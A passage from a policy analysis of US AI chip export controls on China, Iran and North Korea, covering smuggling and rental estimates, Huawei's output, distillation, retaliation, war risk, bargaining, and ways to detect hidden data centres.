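AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected its premises in June 2025, the same month Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The New York Times has since claimed that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Either way, an investigation that takes more than two years gives a buyer time to train several models.

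Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. Epoch AI uses two methods to estimate total smuggling, including what prosecutors missed. The first starts with known allegations of chips being diverted from lawful supply chains, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for error, assumes that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and gets a median of 530,000. The second looks at the Chinese market, where selling smuggled chips is legal, and multiplies the number of dealers by what each sells to get 700,000. The combined median is 660,000.

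All of these figures are uncertain and may be revised. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 solely because of news of the Super Micro indictment. Trade data give some independent support for a large number. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A sixfold gap is rare, even though customs records often differ between countries.

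The controls raise the resale price of smuggled chips to one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Large orders also attract attention. One broker's $120 million order was so big that Nvidia staff inspected the equipment to make sure the customer had installed it properly.

### Renting abroad

Rented capacity may be the largest part of China's compute, and it is the least known. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese customers could be renting at most about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is what remains of the roughly 20 million that chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025, after subtracting those that cloud companies don't own and those that American AI developers use. Journalists have confirmed deals for about 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

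If the figure is 670,000, renting would supply about a quarter of China's compute, which matches the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate for the end of 2026. According to Singh, IFP expected the share to reach a third by the end of 2027, but the November 2026 rule may prevent that. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips within days of the rule, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Unlike a smuggled chip, which keeps working until it breaks, a rented chip can be switched off by its owner.

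The rule may also encourage Chinese firms to rent directly from data centres in the United States, which it does not restrict. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that a limit on foreign data centres alone would have this effect.

Chinese developers can rent newer chips than they can lawfully import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but nobody has confirmed it. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That delay matters little if all the training chips are in one building. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms train models in Southeast Asian data centres and then deploy them in China.

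### Chips made in China

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC is the country's leading foundry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

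SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography machines, so it prints about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC. It can print finer patterns with its older machines, but according to Kumar and Sahu, only about 20% of the chips from its 5-nanometre process work.

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory instead. Most of the others depend on Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or on smuggled supplies, and Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about one chip in six. So some of the output the table counts as Chinese is also leakage. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory.

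Supporters of the controls tend to quote lower figures. Feith, in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei makes 1–2% as much as Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 4%, since a hundredfold increase from there would be four times what Nvidia makes now.

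A data centre much smaller than the world's largest can still train a serious model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* still puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks at 40% utilisation. Actual utilisation is probably lower, because the software for Chinese chips is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the food-delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip was half as fast as an H100, the cluster was close to the size needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

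### What gets through without chips

A state could obtain, as a finished file, any model that it would need more chips to train. The simplest way is to download one that its developer has published. DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fit on three standard eight-chip servers, so a state could download and run a model that it could not have trained.

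Theft would have the same effect for models that their owners keep private. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, which a thief could send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The thief would get only the version that existed that day. Outsiders do not know whether any state has stolen a leading company's model, but less determined people have leaked one. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers.

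A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without touching its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its large R1 model, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The smaller model then solved about 73% of a set of competition mathematics problems. It solved 47% when DeepSeek instead used the kind of trial-and-error training that had produced R1.

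If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in three days.

American companies say that Chinese developers do this to them. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chip controls do nothing to stop this copying, though companies can close such accounts when they find them, and a copied model usually falls short of the original, especially on tasks that the examples don't cover.

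### How long a shortfall lasts

A state that is short of chips can wait for better hardware and better algorithms. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, captures both. Suppose a state needs R times its present effective compute to build a certain model, and its effective compute grows g-fold each year. After t years it has gᵗ times as much, so it can build the model when gᵗ = R, which gives

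t = ln R ÷ ln g

If each year the state's hardware grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, g is 15, and a tenfold shortfall delays the state by about 10 months. If controls freeze its hardware and only the algorithms improve, g is 3, and the same shortfall delays it by 2.1 years.

The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Their data fitted halving times from five to 14 months, which means the compute needed falls between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

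| Yearly growth in effective compute | Threefold shortfall | Tenfold | Thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow algorithms, frozen hardware) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 (central estimate, frozen hardware) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 5.3 (fast algorithms, frozen hardware) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 15 (growing hardware as well) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Other estimates of efficiency gains widen the range. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that efficiency in image recognition had doubled every 16 months. At that rate, it would take 4.4 years to offset a tenfold shortfall in compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the efficiency of language models was improving about fourfold a year, which would shorten the delay to 1.7 years. So even if everyone agrees on the size of the shortfall, the length of the delay is uncertain by a factor of about three.

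China's hardware is growing, but less than fivefold a year. Huawei's 2026 output would increase the country's stock of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents about 1.4-fold, not counting new smuggling or chips from other Chinese makers. With threefold progress in algorithms, g is about 4.3, and a sevenfold shortfall like the one in the customs data delays China by about 16 months.

The formula assumes that a state with few chips benefits from better algorithms as fast as everyone else. That is reasonable while developers publish their methods. If they kept them secret, the state would have to find its own, which takes experiments that use compute. The formula also covers only the ability to build one model, and a state that can do that may still be unable to run many copies.

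### Reaching a fixed capability and catching the leader

The delay before a state reaches a given capability differs from its distance behind the leader. Suppose two states start level, and the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year while controls hold the other's growth to threefold. The contained state reaches the leader's first-year level after about two and a half years, and its second-year level after nearly five. It can eventually reach any given level, but the delay is longer for each successive one. Its distance behind the leader, measured by how long ago the leader had the same effective compute, grows by about seven months every year.

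Outsiders who fear a particular capability, such as a model that can break into power grids, should care about when it arrives, because they can use the time before then to repair the software it would attack. An army that expects to fight with its best AI against the other side's best cares more about how far the other side is behind the frontier. Controls could give that army a lasting advantage even if they only delay the other side's progress.

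Published gaps between American and Chinese models usually measure how long ago the best American models were at China's present level. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American senators cited estimates of six to nine months in November 2026. China will probably take longer than that to match today's best American models, because its effective compute is probably growing more slowly than America's.

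The shortfall in compute that such a lag implies depends on the leader's growth rate. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lag of six to nine months implies a four- to eightfold shortfall, a range that includes the sevenfold ratio in the customs data. The match may be partly luck. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly more than all leading designers sold in the previous four years, so the world's stock is growing just over twofold a year. If the frontier's effective compute grew only at that rate, multiplied by three for better algorithms, a sevenfold shortfall would produce a lag of about a year. A lag of six to nine months would then mean that Chinese developers were doing better than expected from their chips, which distillation and rented capacity could explain.

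Test scores suggest a smaller gap than the estimates in months. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford report that put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, down from over 30 percentage points in May 2023. They also say that DeepSeek's V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive programming tests. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a small difference can hide a larger one on harder work. DeepSeek acknowledged that V4 trailed the leading closed models in general knowledge. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone with a few servers is roughly as far behind the frontier as Chinese developers are.

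### Have the controls worked?

Kumar and Sahu conclude that the gap in chips has widened while the gap in models has narrowed. Supporters of the controls emphasise the chips and critics emphasise the models, partly because they disagree about what the controls were for. Building one good model takes a small part of a country's compute, but running it for an army or an economy takes far more, and here the shortage seems real. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article written after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, concluded that the shortage was holding them back. It cited an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

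None of this establishes what the controls caused. A fair test would compare China's progress with what it would have achieved had sales continued, which first requires estimating how many chips its companies would have bought. One clue is their licence applications, which in six months asked for 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs. Those chips would provide more compute than ChinaTalk estimates China has in total, but some applicants probably asked for more than they wanted because they expected officials to cut their orders. The test would also have to separate American refusals from Beijing's decision to block H200s, which cannot count as a success for the controls.

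A control on chips also takes several years to show its full effect, because the old stock must first wear out or become too slow. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800s that it had bought lawfully before October 2023. The model's success was evidence that the first rule was too loose, but it came too early to test the tighter one.

If a Chinese developer matches an American score partly by training on American models' outputs, its score is misleading evidence of what it could have done alone. Researchers could get better evidence by testing models on new private problems, counting how many users each developer can serve, and comparing Chinese companies that lost access to chips with similar ones that did not. The November 2026 rule offers a chance to make that comparison. If rented chips matter as much as IFP thinks, companies that relied on them should release weaker or later models in 2027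 than those that trained on Huawei chips. Researchers would have to record that prediction now, before they know the results.

### The same sum for Iran or North Korea

No comparable estimates exist for Iran or North Korea, so any calculation for them must rely on assumptions. Both countries lawfully import almost no advanced chips and make almost none, so they would have to smuggle or rent them. If front companies smuggled in 1,000 H100s and rented 700 more in a foreign data centre, the smuggled chips would be less than 0.2 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates China received. One broker on Epoch's list sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, so 1,000 might cost around $50 million. North Korea could afford that. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

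A developer with 100,000 H100s would have about 59 times as many chips as the small state's 1,700. If the state's hardware stayed fixed and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would need 3.7 years to reach what that developer can train today. Its chips are also split between two places, so they could not easily work on one model. Downloading a model would work much better. The state's delay is therefore the shorter of the time it needs to train a good enough model and the time until someone else publishes or loses control of one.

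At present, Iran and North Korea would wait much less time for a capable open-weight model than they would need to train their own, and much of that wait depends on China. Export controls that slow Chinese developers also slow the open-weight models that these states can use. Denying chips to China, which may be deterrable, can therefore delay poorer states that may not be. But the delay lasts only as long as China's own lag behind the frontier, unless Chinese developers stop publishing their models' weights.

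## How target states and suppliers respond to denial

A government that cannot buy advanced chips can subsidise domestic production, withhold something the other side needs, or put pressure on countries that trade with both. Companies that lose sales can lobby to get them back. Nearly all the evidence comes from China. Iran and North Korea have fewer ways to respond.

### Subsidised substitution

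A state can pay its own companies to make what it can't import, but in China money alone had disappointing results. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that about $150 billion of public funding has gone into an effort, begun in 2014–15, to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips with domestic production by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 30%. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips, which generally worked better, so domestic suppliers struggled to find customers for their more advanced products.

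The controls gave those customers a reason to switch. A company that might lose its foreign supplier next year will put up with a worse domestic product now, and its orders help the domestic maker improve. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms had 10–15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, past the government's target of 30%. According to Bresnick, the government also told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and told chip plants to buy half of their tools at home.

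CSIS thinks the gains in equipment probably come mostly from tools for older chips. Market share is also a poor measure of quantity. If a country makes 100,000 AI chips and imports 300,000, the domestic share is 25%. If imports fall to 100,000, the share rises to 50%, even though the country makes no more chips and has half as many in total. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Part of that rise is probably due to Washington and Beijing blocking imports.

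### Rare earths and American policy

China can also retaliate by restricting materials whose supply it dominates. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and refines most of the rare earths used in strong magnets. Other countries can build their own mines and refineries, but this takes years.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, during the dispute over President Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.

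The clearest effect on chip policy came that autumn, when China's retaliation undid an extension of US restrictions in about six weeks. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, which closed an obvious way round the Entity List. China responded in October with much broader rare-earth controls. They covered foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts how both governments shelved their measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month.

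Rare earths may also have led to the decision to sell H200s that December, but this is less certain. Bresnick thinks the minerals "spooked" Washington into a less aggressive technology policy. But Nvidia had been lobbying for months, and the administration wanted a share of the revenue, so it might have approved the sales anyway.

The threat has since become less effective. In November 2026 the United States restricted rented computing, and China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated an understanding between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. A week later, it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* points out that reimposing the rare-earth controls would end a truce that China also wants. The suspension is also only partial. China still forbids exports to American military users,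 according to an analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Beijing is in effect trying to deter containment by threatening to withhold materials, but as is usual with such threats, carrying it out would hurt both sides. North Korea has no comparable material. Iran's nearest equivalent is its position on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil has to pass.

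### Third countries and suppliers

Countries that trade with both sides face pressure from each. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared the owner would move technology out of Europe. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The case showed other governments how quickly China could hurt their industries, although the Dutch had not been enforcing an American chip control.

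The November 2026 US rule gives Malaysian data centres until February 2027 to get US licences for their large Chinese customers or drop them, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, forfeited its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Some operators had already written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if US rules changed. People in the industry expect some smaller operators to smuggle their chips into China instead of renting them to Chinese customers.

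Chip suppliers lobby because the sums are large. At about $30,000 each, the 879,000 chips that Washington had approved for China by May 2026 would be worth roughly $26 billion. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, suggests that Nvidia also wants many customers, including Chinese ones, because a few American developers could bargain hard over chip prices if they came to dominate AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to loosen the rules.

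The US government also has money at stake. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that H200s carry a 25% tariff, which could bring in more than $6 billion if every approved chip shipped. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

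Lobbying doesn't always work. Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, attributes the November 2026 rule to the scandal over which Huang lost his job, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Trump then helped Huang return to Nvidia 11 days after he left. Chatham House argues that American chip policy has become so erratic that allies in the supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan, cannot plan around it.

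### Does selling older chips keep a rival dependent?

Nvidia's case for selling to China rests largely on its software. Developers write programs for CUDA, the company's programming platform, and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to use another company's chips. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who can buy its older chips will stay with CUDA, and Huawei will lose the customers it needs in order to improve. Washington would also keep the power to cut those developers off later.

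Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that denial has had the opposite effect. He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding. He writes that Chinese firms will not build billion-dollar businesses on chips they could lose access to when an American administration changes, and that Huawei has gained the most from their caution.

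A commentary from the Asia Society replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the controls. Bresnick adds that Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips again, so it will keep subsidising its own industry however many chips Nvidia sells. On this view, sales add to China's compute but do little to slow its chipmakers. Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity, so it could probably sell every good chip it makes even with competition from Nvidia. The Asia Society commentary also predicts that imports would free some of Huawei's chips for export. Some of those could go to states that are not allowed to buy any American chips.

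Whether foreign sales leave a country with more chips or fewer depends partly on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a country makes a million chips this year and its output grows 60% a year, but selling it another million foreign chips a year would cut that growth to 40%. After two years the country would have a total of 4.4 million chips with the foreign sales and 2.6 million without them. It would still have slightly more with the sales after five years, but fewer after six. If the sales cut growth only to 55%, it would take eight years before they left the country with fewer chips.

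A government that fears a particular military capability within three years should therefore refuse to sell in either case. One that cares mainly about who leads the chip industry in 2040 might sell, provided the sales slow the rival's industry, though nobody has measured how much they would.

### Beijing's refusal of the H200

The H200 is a useful test because in 2026 Washington was willing to sell it and Beijing could choose whether to let it in. Chinese customs blocked the chip in January, and the first deliveries came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter,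 and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to October. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that this total also includes other chips of the same generation. Many of the chips in Hong Kong may still be unsold, or the stockpile figure may be too high.

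Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies had applied for 3.4 million chips, so limited permission from Beijing, rather than weak demand, explains the "paucity of orders" from China that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

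This counts against the simplest form of the dependence argument. Chinese developers may still prefer Nvidia, but their government can overrule them, as it did in 2026. The other side's prediction was only slightly more accurate, because China let in so few chips that it gained little compute from the licences. The chips it did allow fit Bresnick's view that China imports what it needs while building its own industry. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and give priority to Chinese chips for running finished models.

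The refusal does not show what China would have done if the United States had never imposed controls. Beijing may have turned down the H200 because it no longer trusted the supplier after four years of changing rules, as Castro's argument would predict. It may also have been waiting for a better offer. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years.

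The localisation figures have a similar weakness. China now has about half of the world's capacity for making older chips, which faced much looser controls, so its subsidies can work without denial. But Chinese toolmakers made little progress until the controls gave their customers a reason to switch. The controls probably sped up substitution that the government already wanted, but selling chips now would not necessarily slow it down again.

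For North Korea, which has no advanced chip industry for imports to undercut, selling chips would simply add compute.

### Does denial make war likelier?

Denial can give a state a reason to fight sooner. Suppose victory would be worth V to it, its chance of winning is w and fighting would cost C. If it expects peace to be worth P, war looks better when

wV − C > P

With V at 100, w at 0.5 and C at 40, war is worth 10. A state that expects 30 from peace will not fight. If denial convinces it that its position will keep getting worse, leaving peace worth only 5, it has a reason to fight while it still can. Japan was in roughly this position in 1941. The United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped the supply that summer. Japanese planners could calculate how many months their reserves would last, and Japan attacked in December.

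But denial also weakens the army that would fight. If it cuts the chance of winning to 0.4, war is worth nothing and the state is better off at peace. A shortage of chips is less urgent than a shortage of oil, because an army can keep using the chips it has. It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders expect to fall far behind, since their country's best models are only months behind America's.

The danger seems greatest in Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies use. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that if Beijing concluded that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered.

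China could gain from attacking TSMC's plants in Taiwan even if it did not capture them. When China and the United States both bought their best chips from TSMC, destroying the plants would have hurt both countries. China now has much less access to those chips and so less to lose, while American developers need them more than before. A blockade of Taiwan could have a similar effect. Taking over working plants is less plausible, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who might leave.

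That dependence also gives the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, which should make an attack riskier. TSMC's new plants in Arizona will weaken this reason over time. If China attacked, it would still lose its supply of less advanced Taiwanese chips and much of its foreign trade. Its claim to the island is decades older than the chip controls, so chips would be at most one of several considerations.

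The four years of peace since October 2022 are almost no evidence of whether the controls changed the risk of war. If the controls had doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the chance of four peaceful years would have fallen only from 96% to 92%.

Some argue that a small gap between rivals is more dangerous than a large one. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that major wars are most likely when a rising power has nearly caught up with the leading one. In AI, a developer with a six-month lead cannot pause for a year to test a dangerous system without being overtaken, but one with a two-year lead can. Denial that widens the gap might therefore make both war and careless development less likely.

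Organski's argument is about the size of the gap, while the lesson from Japan in 1941 is about how fast the weaker side expects to decline, so both could be right. A wide and stable gap may be fairly safe, but while a government is using denial to create one, its rival sees its own position getting worse. This should be less of a problem with Iran or North Korea, which are already far behind and have little prospect of matching American AI.

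### Trading controls for limits

A government can offer to lift its controls in return for concessions. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei suggested that democracies use their lead in AI to isolate their worst adversaries until those states would be better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else. Such a bargain could include limits on training runs or inspections of data centres. Triolo, who quotes the idea, thinks its supporters misjudge how a superpower would react to isolation.

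The clearest trade so far has been over rare earths, in the 2025 truce. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the 2026 summits did produce a channel for AI safety. According to Bessent, they also produced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which he presented as separate from the competition over AI.

Chatham House considers chip controls a weak bargaining asset because smuggling and better algorithms reduce the harm the controls do. The same developments make an offer to lift the controls less valuable each year, so a government that plans to trade them away should probably do so early. It should also prefer concessions it can take back. Delivered chips stay with the buyer, but a data centre can cut off rented computing if the customer turns inspectors away. Miller notes that the Trump administration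 did little to use rented computing as leverage before restricting it.

A state that cannot be deterred may still accept a trade. In the earlier example, a state expects to gain 80 from its programme and faces a 20% chance of punishment. If the heaviest loss that others can credibly threaten is 300, the threat reduces the programme's expected value by only 60, to 20. An offer worth 30 for giving up the programme would then change the state's decision.

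But the state has to believe the offer will last. If it thinks there is an even chance that a later president or Congress will withdraw the benefits, the offer is worth only 15 and the state will keep building. It has reason to doubt American policy, because while the administration was licensing H200s, members of Congress were promoting a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

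A state may also accept an offer and keep building in secret. If it receives chips before inspectors arrive, it has given up nothing, and if it is two years from finishing a weapon, a year of talks gives it half the time it needs. A state that first agrees to something hard to reverse, such as dismantling a data centre, gives better evidence that it means to comply.

The US–China truce gives both governments time, and each may hope to need the other less by the time it ends. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, when the tariff truce also expires. Meanwhile China is building up its chip industry, and American officials are urging other countries to find minerals outside China.

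## Detecting and verifying an AI weapons programme

A government that supplies chips to a rival in exchange for limits on its AI needs to know whether the rival is keeping to those limits. One that withholds chips needs to know how many the rival obtained anyway, and one that is considering an attack needs to know where the targets are. No country has publicly reported finding a hidden military AI programme or inspecting a declared one. The evidence on detection and verification comes from researchers who map ordinary commercial data centres, from the record of nuclear inspections, and from designs and prototypes for checking AI chips.

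### Observation and verification

Outsiders can observe a programme without its owner's consent through satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence, known in arms control as national technical means. Verification, however, needs the owner's cooperation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. For AI, one party could attest to the size of another's training run, the results of its safety tests or the uses of its finished model.

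If a state refuses inspection, outsiders can rely only on observation and whatever its foreign suppliers will reveal. A server maker in Taiwan or a data centre in Malaysia can share its records even when the customer's government admits no inspectors. Once the chips are in the state's own buildings, outsiders have to infer what happens to them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for warnings that are reliable and early, meaning that they come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Observers who spot the foundations may therefore have a year or more to respond. If they notice the site only when it starts running, a training run could be over in 100 days.

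### Satellites, heat and electricity

A cluster of 29,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and draws about 40 MW, or roughly 1.3 kW per chip including the servers. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that massive chillers are a key reason why outsiders can find large data centres. Epoch AI studies the cooling equipment in satellite images, compares it with permits and hardware specifications, and estimates how many chips it could serve. Its work on Huawei's Horinger site suggests that this is possible even without the host country's invitation.

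Commercial satellites can already monitor large AI data centres without any government's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the images as an independent check on what companies publish. They work best on sites that nobody has tried to hide. The largest campuses cover several square kilometres, and Epoch AI's *Data center sizes* gives 11 square kilometres for Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. But a site with 10,000 H100 chips could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, which a state could put inside an existing factory.

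Thermal images can show whether a finished building is operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations often shows that a new site has started operating days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu sells such images, so independent tests on disguised sites would be better evidence. A state could hide the heat by discharging it into a river or by putting the chips beside a steelworks, which is already hot.

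Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its demand hardly changes at night, while an office's drops sharply. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so a steady 40 MW load is unusual but far from unique to data centres.

Utilities already keep these records, but a government that refuses inspectors is unlikely to hand them over. Such a government can also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from MIRI, notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, so a covert power plant of that size is at least conceivable.

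### Sales records, spies and intercepted messages

Tracking chips from the factory may be easier than searching for the building that houses them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Sales records are therefore a better guide to who bought chips than to where the chips are.

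Chip sales records don't show who has the chips if the buyer is a front company or resells them. In the Megaspeed case, investigators suspected a problem because import records didn't match Nvidia's own count, but the mismatch didn't show which country had the missing chips. Companies already keep sales records, although no international body collects them. Records of other purchases can help, because a data centre also needs transformers, chillers and networking equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND paper, suggests asking the suppliers of those parts as well.

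People who work on a secret project can reveal things that images can't, such as who ordered it and what it is for. MIRI's report counts spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as human sources, and rates them highly feasible with less than a year of preparation. For example, an exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. But human sources can lie or repeat rumours, and a small project has few people who might talk.

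AI may make human espionage both more valuable and more dangerous. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, forecasts that cheap technical collection and widespread disinformation will make human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

Signals intelligence, which governments already use, includes intercepting calls and messages and hacking into the computers of developers, data centres and chipmakers. It could uncover a training schedule or a purchase order, but it would collect much less from a project that keeps its computers off outside networks and carries its data in by hand.

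### How large a data centre could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how sites become harder to detect as they get smaller. The power figures in the table are rounded, and the counts of data centres exclude the many factories and offices that might look like them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on so small a building | 335–1,325 |
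| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

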